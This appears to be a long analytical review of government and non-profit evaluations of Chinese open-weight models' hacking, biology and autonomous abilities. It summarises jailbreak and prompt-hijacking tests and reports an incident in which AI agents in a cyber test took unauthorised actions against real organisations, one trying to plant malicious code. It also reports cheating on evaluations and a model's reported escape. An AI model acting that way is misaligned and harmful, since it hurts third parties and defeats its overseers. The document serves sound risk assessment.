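CAISI can also use the method to fill in missing results. It ran V4 Pro on only some of the CTF-Archive-Diamond challenges and estimated the rest. It used other models' results to judge how difficult the missing challenges are, then used the formula to calculate V4 Pro's chance of solving each one, which produced an overall score of 32%. This assumes that V4 Pro finds the same challenges hard as other models do, and the estimate will be wrong if it is unusually weak or strong on the missing ones. CAISI marks the score as an estimate but doesn't say how many challenges the model attempted.

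That matters because CTF-Archive-Diamond was the only cyber benchmark in the V4 Pro assessment. In the GLM-5.2 report two months later, CAISI still used the estimated 32% for V4 Pro and had no ExploitBench score for it. The claim that GLM-5.2 "probably" had the highest cyber ability of any open-weight model is suitably cautious, since part of the comparison with V4 Pro, its closest Chinese rival, relied on a prediction.

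Using a single number also means assuming that a more capable model has higher odds of success on every task, by the same ratio. Real models are less consistent. Anthropic's Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 by more than 16 points on ExploitBench but scored about five points lower on CTF-Archive-Diamond, though the second difference is within the margin of error. Ranking models by average ability would hide Mythos Preview's particular strength in building exploits, which may be the skill an attacker wants.

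### How many months behind

Like UK AISI, CAISI measures the capability gap by how much earlier an American model at about the same level came out. V4 Pro performed similarly to OpenAI's GPT-5, so CAISI put the gap at about eight months. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, suggesting a gap of only about two months.

Scores on individual benchmarks help explain the disagreement. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience, a science benchmark. It trailed by 14 to 17 points on capture-the-flag challenges, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. A developer that reported mostly mathematics and science results could truthfully claim to be level with Opus 4.6.

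CAISI's results fit two explanations for V4 Pro's weakness on PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used, neither of which is public. Its developers could have trained it on material close to the public tests. Alternatively, the public tests may not show how far V4 Pro trails other leading models, because nearly all leading models now score above 90% on several of them.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* criticised another part of the assessment, CAISI's claim that the gap between the two countries is widening. It noted that Artificial Analysis' index showed a fairly steady gap, and suggested that CAISI probably has a political agenda. The two measures use different tasks, so both could be right, but their disagreement shows that the trend in a gap measured in months depends heavily on the choice of tests.

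A more basic problem with using the eight-month figure to assess catastrophic risk is that CAISI gave equal weight to five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Cyber counted for only a fifth of the result. V4 Pro was good at mathematics and weak at hacking, so the overall figure probably understates how far it trailed the American models in cyber.

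CAISI corrected this in the GLM-5.2 report by estimating cyber ability separately. It found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and similar in cyber ability to Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, so the gaps were about six months overall and four in cyber. UK AISI used different tests and also placed GLM-5.2 near Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, which is good support for CAISI's cyber estimate.

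The fall in the estimated overall gap, from eight months for V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2, does not establish that the actual gap shrank. The 15 benchmarks that CAISI lists for the later estimate include no test of abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weakest fields. Leaving it out could have narrowed the measured gap even if the models had not changed.

A gap measured in months can also understate a difference in ability. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind in cyber, but Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April, scored more than two and a half times as high on ExploitBench. The estimate measures how long ago an American model reached GLM-5.2's level, so it leaves out how far the leading models had advanced since then.

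When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, it said it was holding back the weights because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). NIST later called it the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity tasks so far and estimated that it trailed leading American systems by about four months, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Reuters gave no benchmarks, scores or margin of error, and did not specify whether the four months referred to cyber ability or general ability, which matters a lot when comparing the figure with the two for GLM-5.2.

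The House Homeland Security Committee cited NIST's finding in November and argued that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. That conclusion seems right, but GLM-5.2 supported it before GLM-5.3 did. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was only about four months behind in June.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the most notable later release. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, expected it to become the strongest open-weight model once Moonshot published the weights. Its reported strengths included security work. CAISI does not appear to have assessed it by the end of November 2026.

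### Refusals and hijacking

CAISI tested resistance to misuse in two of the four assessments, of the DeepSeek models in 2025 and of GLM-5.2 in 2026. For GLM-5.2, it wrote 30 cyber requests and gave each an openly malicious purpose, because many hacking questions also have legitimate uses. It submitted the requests first without a jailbreak and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on the model. GLM-5.2 refused most requests in both cases. It resisted misuse much better than DeepSeek's R1-0528, which complied with 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak in the 2025 assessment, though the two tests may have differed.

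With only 30 requests, each answer changes the result by more than three percentage points. More importantly, a sensible attacker wouldn't announce a malicious purpose. When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten ExploitBench tasks in neutral language, it never refused, even though each task could run to 300 messages. The refusals would probably stop a careless amateur, but someone who knew how to break an attack into ordinary technical jobs could avoid them.

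In the hijacking tests, the model worked as an office assistant with access to simulated email, calendars and documents. CAISI hid instructions in this material and checked whether the model followed them. None of the 31 public attacks that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 succeeded. In a test of this kind in 2025, attackers got DeepSeek V3.1 to send phishing emails in 48% of cases, compared with none for GPT-5, according to Cybernews.

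CAISI then used an automated system to invent new attacks and improve them against each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. This harder test is weaker evidence than the test with public attacks because it covered only one malicious task and one delivery method, compared with four tasks and three methods.

Hijacking is a serious problem for a company that lets a model handle its email. It is less relevant to catastrophic misuse of an open-weight model, because someone who wants to attack a power grid can download the model and instruct it directly.

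CAISI reported no refusal or hijacking tests in its assessments of Kimi K2 Thinking and V4 Pro. However, its GLM-5.2 report included safeguard tests of a DeepSeek V4 model and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 for comparison. Counting tests by report title alone would miss these.

### Biology, chemistry and autonomous action

| Assessment | Cyber ability | Refusals and hijacking | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | Yes | Both | None in CAISI's summary |
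| Kimi K2 Thinking | Yes | Neither | None |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Yes, partly estimated | Neither | None |
| GLM-5.2 | Yes | Both | Refusals and detail only |

Of the four reports, only the one on GLM-5.2 clearly describes a test on sensitive biology. CAISI asked each model a private set of biology questions and measured how often it fully complied and how much relevant detail it gave. The measure of detail was the percentage of expected keywords in the answer.

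GLM-5.2 answered more of the questions, and in more detail, than the American models did, but it answered fewer than other Chinese models. Public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, so a user who got past a refusal with one might have received a worse answer than a user who asked directly.

CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so a wrong laboratory procedure could score well if it contained the right keywords. A model that confidently gave useless instructions would look more dangerous than one that gave a short, accurate answer. The results are good evidence that GLM-5.2 has weaker refusals in biology than American models, but almost no evidence about whether it could help someone make a pathogen.

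CAISI could have measured this with existing kinds of test. For example, OpenAI tested gpt-oss with questions about faulty laboratory procedures, which have right and wrong answers and a human expert score for comparison. A private version would let the government find out how much a model knows without publishing dangerous details. CAISI may have done such work and kept the results secret, but then hospitals, DNA synthesis companies and foreign governments can't use them to decide how worried to be.

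Some of the general science tests include biology and chemistry. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.8 on GPQA Diamond, which has questions in both subjects, and scored 74.5% on FrontierScience, compared with 79.5% for Opus 4.8. CAISI ran only the part of FrontierScience based on science olympiads, though, and left out the open-ended problems meant to resemble pieces of real research. A model that does well on olympiad chemistry knows a lot of chemistry, but making a chemical weapon also requires someone to obtain materials, fix failed reactions and avoid poisoning themselves. An exam doesn't show whether a model can help with any of this.

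None of the assessments directly tests dangerous autonomous action. PortBench and the cyber benchmarks measure some of the skills a model would need to act on its own, because the model works alone for many steps, but a person still chooses the goal and confines the model to a test environment. CAISI did not report whether any of these models would try to escape such an environment, copy itself elsewhere, deceive its operators or pursue a goal that nobody had given it. The hijacking tests don't cover this either, because they measure whether a model obeys an outsider's instructions.

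### Altered models and longer attacks

CAISI did not remove the models' trained refusals or train the models further. The refusals probably made little difference to GLM-5.2's cyber scores, but in a test of biological ability a refusal could easily look like a lack of knowledge. Someone with the weights could also train GLM-5.2 on thousands of successful exploits, which might make it considerably more capable. CAISI's scores are therefore a minimum estimate of the capability a well-funded attacker could get from the models.

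Switching off the filters around the American models makes the comparison of ability fairer, but the public can't use the unfiltered versions. Anyone can download the GLM-5.2 that scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, while the version of GPT-5.5 that scored 40.7% was available only to testers and others with special access. An attacker without such access may therefore find GLM-5.2 more useful than expected from its rank.

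The cyber tasks in CAISI's own assessments also cover only parts of an attack. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed like Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, on long simulated attacks. That put GLM-5.2 about seven months behind instead of four. If that difference is real, CAISI's tests make GLM-5.2 look closer to the leading American models than it would be in a complete attack.

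## Evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and the joint test of Kimi K3

UK AISI has tracked the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023, but it did not publish an analysis of how far open-weight models trail closed ones until July 2026. That analysis covered GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. A few days later, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint test of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Both reports cover only cyber ability.

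### Short tasks and a long attack

The 70 short tasks in the July study include finding and exploiting software flaws, attacking websites, breaking cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). The 18 easiest are followed by 25 that suit someone with one to three years of security experience, 19 that suit someone with three to ten, and the eight hardest. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. UK AISI found this at all four levels of difficulty, not just on average. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months before it.

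The limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt could have distorted these matches. Another 2026 study by UK AISI showed that raising such limits changes both a model's measured ability and how fast the leading models seem to improve. UK AISI therefore repeated the comparison with its full set of 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task, and the same closed models were the closest matches. Cheating is harder to rule out, because UK AISI reported in the same month that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations but did not say whether it had checked the open-weight results for it.

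The long attack has 32 steps and takes place on "The Last Ones", the simulated corporate network. The model starts with access to the network. It has to scout the network, exploit a website, steal passwords and move from machine to machine. Later it has to reverse-engineer software, tamper with the system that builds the company's code, and copy out the data. TechInformed points out that the later steps take longer and require more specialist knowledge. A model that reaches step 16 has therefore done much less than half the work.

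UK AISI gave each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. Overall it got about as far as Opus 4.5. V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading cyber model even when new.

| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
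| Short tasks | Level with Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Level with Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
| Long attack | Level with Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older | Below Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |
| Cost of one long run | $46 | $1.19 |
| Cost of one short task | $6.12 | $0.28 |

UK AISI considers the long attacks weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few ranges, though results on the other ranges were broadly similar. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. The difference matters because a person could make up for poor planning by directing the model one step at a time, but an amateur couldn't supply an exploit the model couldn't write.

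Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, thinks the larger gap on long attacks shows that open-weight models generalise less well than their test scores suggest. The results fit that explanation, but they come from two models and a few ranges, and Anthropic sells competing closed models.

### Whether the gap is narrowing

UK AISI concluded that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber ability, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The gaps on the short tasks were four and five months, both below the earlier range, which supports the claim that the gap has narrowed.

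The results on long attacks do not support this claim. GLM-5.2's gap of almost seven months falls within the earlier range. V4-Pro's gap must be more than seven months, because V4-Pro lost to a model that was already seven months old. UK AISI described the 2025 tests only as similar and did not publish their scores, so nobody outside the institute can check whether the two ranges come from the same mix of short tasks and long attacks.

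Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. If open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind, one would match it between early August and early November. UK AISI warned against such forecasts because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were among the largest jumps in cyber ability it had ever measured. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of UK AISI's expert-level tasks, and no model could complete any of them before April 2025. UK AISI still warned that open models could soon gain similar abilities, according to MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*.

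### What an attempt costs

A run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. UK AISI also compared costs on the short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, about two and a half times as much as GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but UK AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so actual costs may differ.

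An attacker could make 71 long runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. Most of the extra runs would probably be wasted, because V4-Pro tends to stall early in a long attack. The low price is more useful on short tasks, where an attacker could try the same exploit many times or against many targets.

### Tests that UK AISI did not publish

The July study disclosed that UK AISI had tested open-weight models internally in 2025. It did not name them, but the plural "models" implies at least two. DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and gpt-oss all came out in the period it described. Counting UK AISI's published reports therefore gives only a minimum for the number of models it has tested.

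Earlier statements were no more specific. In February 2025, a month after DeepSeek released R1, a member of the House of Lords asked what the government had done to assess the risk DeepSeek posed to national security. The minister, Vallance (2025), replied in *National Security* that the institute tests advanced systems "wherever they come from, and whether open or closed". He did not say whether it had tested DeepSeek's models.

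In December 2025, UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* said the institute had tested over 30 models since November 2023 and had so far shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. In April 2026, a minister also gave the figure as over 30 (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*), so these totals are too rough to show how many models UK AISI tested in between.

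The Trends Report put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, an estimate UK AISI attributed to external data. UK AISI's own tests from that year had found a gap of six to ten months in cyber. Both estimates could be right, since the external data may have measured general ability. But anyone planning cyber defences around the public estimate would have expected about two months less warning than UK AISI's own tests implied.

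UK AISI disclosed even less about individual models in 2024. In May, UK AISI (2024) published its first test results but identified the models only by colour, so readers could not tell who had developed them. It tested 16 models in its first year, according to MLex's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*. Only two of its 2024 blog posts have a tested model in the title, and both models were closed: an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

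UK AISI published some results on open-weight models before July 2026. In February it reported on whether 14 language models could help with fraud and cybercrime. The models gave little practical help with fraud, but "uncensored" open-weight models posed a higher risk than closed models with safeguards, according to MLex's *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026). Fraud is serious but not catastrophic, so this study wouldn't count toward coverage of catastrophic risk.

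The unpublished tests from 2025 shouldn't count toward coverage either, because the public can't use the results. Even if the July study had named the models, the publication lag would have been between 10 and 18 months. But a missing report doesn't always mean a tester lacked the time or equipment. In at least some cases, UK AISI ran the tests and released only a range of months.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

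The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test advanced models together. Later that year, they jointly tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before the developers deployed them, but they published their joint test of Kimi K3 a week after its launch.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% on average |
| Flaws exploited to run any code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
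| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete runs of The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | None | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 was well behind the leading American models but ahead of GLM-5.2. K3's lead is probably real, since it appears on both tests. Its size is less certain, because CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench six days earlier, three points lower than in the joint test.

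The American models' scores are harder to interpret. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives their average as 76%, much higher than Mythos Preview's 57.2% in CAISI's report on GLM-5.2. The joint test may have used newer models, or given the models more time or better tools. In either case, ExploitBench scores from the two reports should not be combined.

The clearest difference between K3 and the American models is that K3 never built an exploit that let it run arbitrary code. But the test had only 41 tasks, and a model that succeeds 7% of the time would have about a 5% chance of failing them all. The result is good evidence that K3 rarely builds complete exploits of this kind, but it doesn't prove that K3 can't.

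K3's one complete run of The Last Ones is more worrying. UK AISI and CAISI took it to mean that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once someone directs it to and gives it initial access. But K3 was very inconsistent. It averaged 17 steps across ten runs, so the other nine must have averaged only about 15.

An attacker who can keep trying doesn't need a reliable model. If each run succeeds with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in n runs is:

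1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 10%, the chance of at least one success is 65% in ten runs and 90% in 22. But one success in ten runs gives only a very rough estimate of p. The 95% confidence interval for p is about 0.3% to 45%, so the chance of at least one success in ten runs could be anywhere from 3% to almost 100%. On a defended network, an early failure might also alert the defenders, who could then block later attempts.

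K3 might also have done better with a larger token budget. The blogger Zvi noted in *On Kimi K3* that it seemed to use a lot of tokens, and the joint test stopped each run of The Last Ones at 100 million tokens. A model that needs more tokens for the same work would reach that limit at an earlier step. An attacker running K3 on private servers could let it continue past that point.

The Decoder suggests that K3 is weak at hacking because of distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Fable's outputs would have taught K3 a lot about programming but little about building exploits. This explanation is plausible, but the joint test doesn't establish it. K3 might score poorly because exploits are harder to learn than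 ordinary programming. Zvi also argues that the two depend on largely the same skills. If so, much of what K3 learned from Fable's programming should have carried over to hacking. If The Decoder is right, someone with the weights might be able to remove much of the weakness by training K3 on exploits.

### What the early test left out

UK AISI and CAISI did not explain how Moonshot's hosting had limited their choice of tests. They may have been reluctant to send private test questions through servers where Moonshot could record them, but they did run The Last Ones, so this concern can't be the whole explanation. Their report has no results from UK AISI's 70 short tasks or CAISI's capture-the-flag challenges, and it does not estimate how many months K3 was behind.

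The narrow joint test was still useful because it gave defenders a measurement from experienced testers when the public had very little other evidence. Zvi collected two informal results from the days after launch. One person found K3 similar to GPT-5.5 on a private cyber benchmark, but a security researcher found it worse than xAI's Grok 4.5 on most of his own tests.

UK AISI and CAISI did not list what they changed in the August 12 update, but it does not appear to include a new test of the downloaded model. The text still described the release of the weights as a future event, more than two weeks after Moonshot had released them, and cited the hosting problem. The main scores also match those The Decoder reported in July.

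By November 25, 2026, 17 weeks after the weights came out, UK AISI had not listed its planned fuller test of K3 on its blog. It may have tested K3 and kept the results private, as it did with open-weight models in 2025.

An accident at the institute may also have disrupted its plans. On July 28, the day after Moonshot released K3's weights, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AI agents in a cyber test had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations, and one had tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. UK AISI stopped all related evaluations and cut off internal access to its most capable models. Its *Incident Report* attributes 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute has not linked the incident to the missing K3 test, but it had to redesign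 its network controls and monitoring just as the weights became available.

According to Insurance Journal (2026), the American company Frontier Security used UK AISI's free software to run the test in which K3 reportedly escaped, and the institute was not involved. Press accounts of the escape, such as one by Ding and Anderson, describe the test environment as UK AISI's.

UK AISI has not published a test of whether GLM-5.2, V4-Pro or K3 could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. It has run such tests before, and its May 2024 results covered both biology and chemistry. Zvi criticised the lack of standard biology testing for open models. He noted that K3 had beaten Opus and GPT-5.5 on GeneBench-Pro, OpenAI's test of judgement in computational biology, though this does not measure ability in weapons work.

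In October 2026, UK AISI published a biology study of specialised open-weight models that work with proteins. The institute tested whether developers can make these models safer by removing dangerous material from their training data. This worked well at first, but further training might restore the missing abilities.

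## Single-model tests by non-profits, security firms and a rival developer

CAISI and UK AISI measured how well Chinese open-weight models can hack. Neither published a test of whether such a model could carry out a dangerous project on its own or knew enough biology to help someone make a weapon. Other organisations tested some of this. METR tested DeepSeek and Qwen models for autonomous ability in 2025, and SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 in biology as well as cyber in 2026. Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, a competitor's model, and removed the model's refusals for part of the testing.

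### METR and autonomous ability

In 2025, METR published reports on DeepSeek-V3 (February 12), DeepSeek-R1 (March 5), and a group of DeepSeek and Qwen models (June 27). The R1 report came out about six weeks after DeepSeek released the model. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists all three with the label "No company involvement" and states that METR takes no payment for this work.

METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025) tested R1 on 76 tasks in which it had to type commands, read the results and try again. Most concern cyberattacks, AI research, general software engineering, or the skills a model would need to copy itself to other machines and keep running there. The tasks took human experts between five minutes and eight hours each. METR keeps most of them private so they don't end up in training data.

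METR ran R1 inside a program that made it plan and then choose between actions. At each step, R1 proposed six commands, three that followed its plan and three that did not. R1 then scored each command twice on a scale from −2 to 2, and the program ran the one with the highest average. Each attempt could use up to 8 million tokens and 10 hours.

METR turned the results into a single figure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the model would complete half the time. To find it, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

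p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. METR estimated R1's horizon at slightly over 35 minutes. If β were 1, R1 would complete about a third of tasks that take a person 70 minutes and about a fifth of those that take 140.

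R1 did slightly better than OpenAI's o1-preview and much worse than the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so METR concluded that R1 did not introduce a new level of dangerous ability. A 50% success rate is also a lenient standard. At an 80% success rate, none of the models METR compared could handle tasks longer than 20 minutes.

METR's tasks are all easier than the real cybercrime and self-replication they represent. A model that fails at tasks like these is therefore unlikely to be capable of either, but matching human experts on every task wouldn't necessarily make a model dangerous.

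R1's result also shows that public coding scores can be a very poor guide to autonomous ability, and anyone relying on them would have greatly overestimated the hazard R1 added. DeepSeek had trained R1 to reason at length before answering, and it beat V3 by 30 percentage points on LiveCodeBench and 38 on Codeforces, two tests of competitive programming. But its time horizon was only about two minutes longer than V3's 33 minutes.

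METR also gave R1 six machine-learning problems from RE-Bench, its test of AI research ability. A model that could do AI research might speed up the development of more dangerous models. METR split a budget of 16 hours into 32 runs of 30 minutes and kept the best result. With that budget, R1 performed about as well as a human expert at the 28th percentile, and about as well as OpenAI's o1 did with one hour. METR judged that R1 probably couldn't significantly speed up research on AI algorithms.

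In its summary, METR rated R1 on a par with the best models from seven months earlier, but the gap varied by test. On the general tasks, R1 performed most like o1-preview, which OpenAI had released about four months before R1. On AI research, it performed most like GPT-4o, which was about eight months older than R1. METR also found R1 between 5 and 28 times cheaper to run, depending on the hosting company.

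METR describes its elicitation of R1 as only moderate. It ran the model through a hosting company rather than on its own servers, and discarded about 3% of runs because of time-outs. R1 had no built-in way to call tools, so METR had it write commands as blocks of text. The model sometimes invented the output of a command it had never run, and it often failed to repair its own code. Less than a week of adjustments improved its results noticeably, and METR thought some basic further training for this kind of work might improve them a great deal. Anyone with the skill and the computers could do that training on R1, whereas only the developer could do it on a closed model.

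METR also did not check whether R1 was deliberately performing below its ability. The test reaches the third step (hazard tasks) on the four-step depth scale, but falls well short of a worst-case test.

The June report covered several models, and METR called its evaluations preliminary. METR found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models had about the same autonomous ability as the leading models of late 2024, again a gap of roughly half a year. The results gave no sign that the new DeepSeek models could do anything dangerous that closed models could not.

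### Kimi K2 Thinking and the end of METR's coverage

METR tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking much faster. According to the update log in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR added an estimate for the model on November 19, 2025. That was 13 days after the release date CAISI gives, November 6, and more than three weeks before CAISI's own assessment.

Thirteen days is close to the minimum for a METR evaluation. METR says one usually takes at least one to two weeks, because its staff have to set up the model, run each task six times and check successful runs for cheating. For an open-weight model, METR also has to find a hosting company that runs the model correctly and keeps no record of what customers send, since a stored copy of the private tasks could end up in someone's training data.

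The result, however, was much thinner than the R1 report. METR placed K2 Thinking on its chart of time horizons but wrote no separate evaluation of it. On the same day, METR published a full report, prepared in partnership with OpenAI, on that company's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A time horizon combines results from software, machine-learning and security tasks into one number, so it can't show whether a model is unusually good at a particular task, such as breaking into websites. It also measures only what a model can do when asked. METR's tests of Chinese models did not examine whether a model would resist its operators or pursue a goal of its own.

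The forum user louismegatron later used METR's data to calculate that K2 Thinking and R1-0528 could make up for their shorter time horizons, and mostly match the leading American models of their time, by trying every task twice. Commenters objected that this treats attempts as independent. He checked the results for individual tasks and withdrew the claim, because K2 Thinking almost always failed tasks beyond a certain length, while the American models sometimes completed them.

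This analysis was informal, but it bears on attackers who can pay for repeated attempts. Retries help when a model succeeds occasionally, but only cost money when its true chance of success is close to zero. An average success rate can't distinguish these cases, because a model that always solves half its tasks and never solves the rest has the same average as one that solves every task half the time.

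METR moved to a larger set of tasks in early 2026, and louismegatron notes that the new data include no Chinese models. The list of evaluation reports in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* runs to September 2026 but contains no report on a Chinese developer after June 2025. METR has published none on GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, which are all far more capable than R1. Its reassuring findings from 2025 provide very little evidence about models released a year later.

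METR has accepted free access and tokens, though no fees, from DeepSeek's competitors OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It placed R1 level with a recent OpenAI model and reported that R1 was far cheaper. If these ties had biased its work on DeepSeek, one might expect an alarming or dismissive result instead.

### SaferAI's test in cyber and biology

SaferAI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 in August 2026, seven to eleven weeks after Z.ai released the weights. It tested the model through the public online service rather than on a downloaded copy, using tasks in offensive cyber and dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks and was no more than a few months behind the leading American models in both fields.

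In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused neutrally worded exploit tasks. SaferAI's tasks probably looked more like ordinary technical work than openly malicious requests, which would make the two results consistent. SaferAI's result also shows that any filters on the public service did not stop the tasks, which a test of downloaded weights couldn't have shown.

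The biology result is more valuable because SaferAI compared GLM-5.2's ability with that of other models, whereas CAISI had measured only whether it would answer biology questions and in how much detail. But "a few months behind" is vague, and The Next Web, which relied on a TechCrunch report, gives no scores for either field. It also doesn't say whether the biology tasks resembled the faulty-procedure questions in OpenAI's tests or a general exam. The cyber half of the assessment belongs on the third step of the depth scale, but without that detail the biology half could belong on the second or the third.

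Claude Opus 4.7's refusals also weaken the comparison of ability. Because it has no complete cyber score, any estimate of how far GLM-5.2 trails in cyber must rest on GPT-5.5 or on partial results. A refusal gap between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.7 also can't be generalized to all closed models. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI, another safety non-profit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, though developers of closed models can at least repair such flaws.

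SaferAI has no competing model to sell, but it has a position on open weights. Its Henry Papadatos argues that the industry should not release dangerous capabilities openly. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, disagrees. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, and he says that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated, because ransomware gangs can change their methods in a week, which hospitals can't do.

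Both men could accept SaferAI's measurements and still disagree about whether defenders or attackers can put a new model to work faster, because testing the model alone can't settle that. If GLM-5.2 is good at hacking, that skill is useful to both Hugging Face's security team and a ransomware gang.

### Irregular's tests of attacks with many stages

Irregular tested both GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 from the released weights. Its main tool is a set of simulated attacks in which each stage depends on the one before. *CyScenarioBench* explains that Irregular built them because leading models were starting to do too well on existing benchmarks, and because separate hacking puzzles leave out the uncertainty and chains of dependent steps that make real attacks difficult. Irregular particularly wanted to know how much a model could help an operator with little skill.

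GLM-5.2 completed none of these scenarios. It often scouted the network or carried out an early exploit but failed to build on it. It did much better on shorter tasks, solving three that required multi-step exploits and a change of approach after an initial failure. In open-ended searches for flaws in real products, it wrote its own tools and investigated odd behaviour but never completed the assigned objective. Overall, Irregular judged it roughly as capable as Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, but less reliable.

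CAISI and UK AISI had also found GLM-5.2 close to Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks, so three testers using different tasks agree. Irregular and UK AISI both found that GLM-5.2 matched recent closed models on short tasks but fell behind them on long attacks.

GLM-5.3 did better. Irregular published its results in October 2026, between seven and eleven weeks after Z.ai announced the model. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, the model refused nothing and completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, the strongest result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In those three, it used control of one application to reach internal services, built alternative routes through the network, and coordinated its work across several machines. It also operated remote desktops and fixed its own scripts when they failed.

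Thirteen scenarios are too few for a precise estimate. If they were a random sample of such attacks, the 95% confidence interval for the share GLM-5.3 could complete would run from about 5% to 54%. These numbers alone also don't make it certain that GLM-5.3 improved on GLM-5.2. If both models faced the same scenarios and were equally capable, there would be a one-in-eight chance that GLM-5.3 would be the one to complete all three scenarios that only one model completed. Counting a scenario as completed if the model succeeded at least once is also generous, although it suits an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

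Irregular had seen closed models go through the same progression, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. On this measure, GLM-5.3 reached a stage in August 2026 that a closed model had reached about eight months earlier. NIST's estimate that GLM-5.3 trails by about four months would therefore be too short for long attacks. CAISI's four-month estimate for GLM-5.2 was similarly shorter than UK AISI's result on the simulated corporate network.

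### Memorised code

In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source software and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Irregular then reviewed a set of successful runs with the help of an AI agent and found that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of them. The test is meant to measure whether a model can notice a mistake in unfamiliar code, but a model that can reproduce the original code can find the flaw by comparing the two versions.

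In some of the runs that make up the 80%, the remembered code gave GLM-5.3 an early clue. In others it only supported a finding the model had already made, so the figure doesn't mean the model would have failed all of those runs without its memory. The test's rules allowed the model to use remembered code, and Irregular has seen closed models do the same. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent it, because the code is already in the model.

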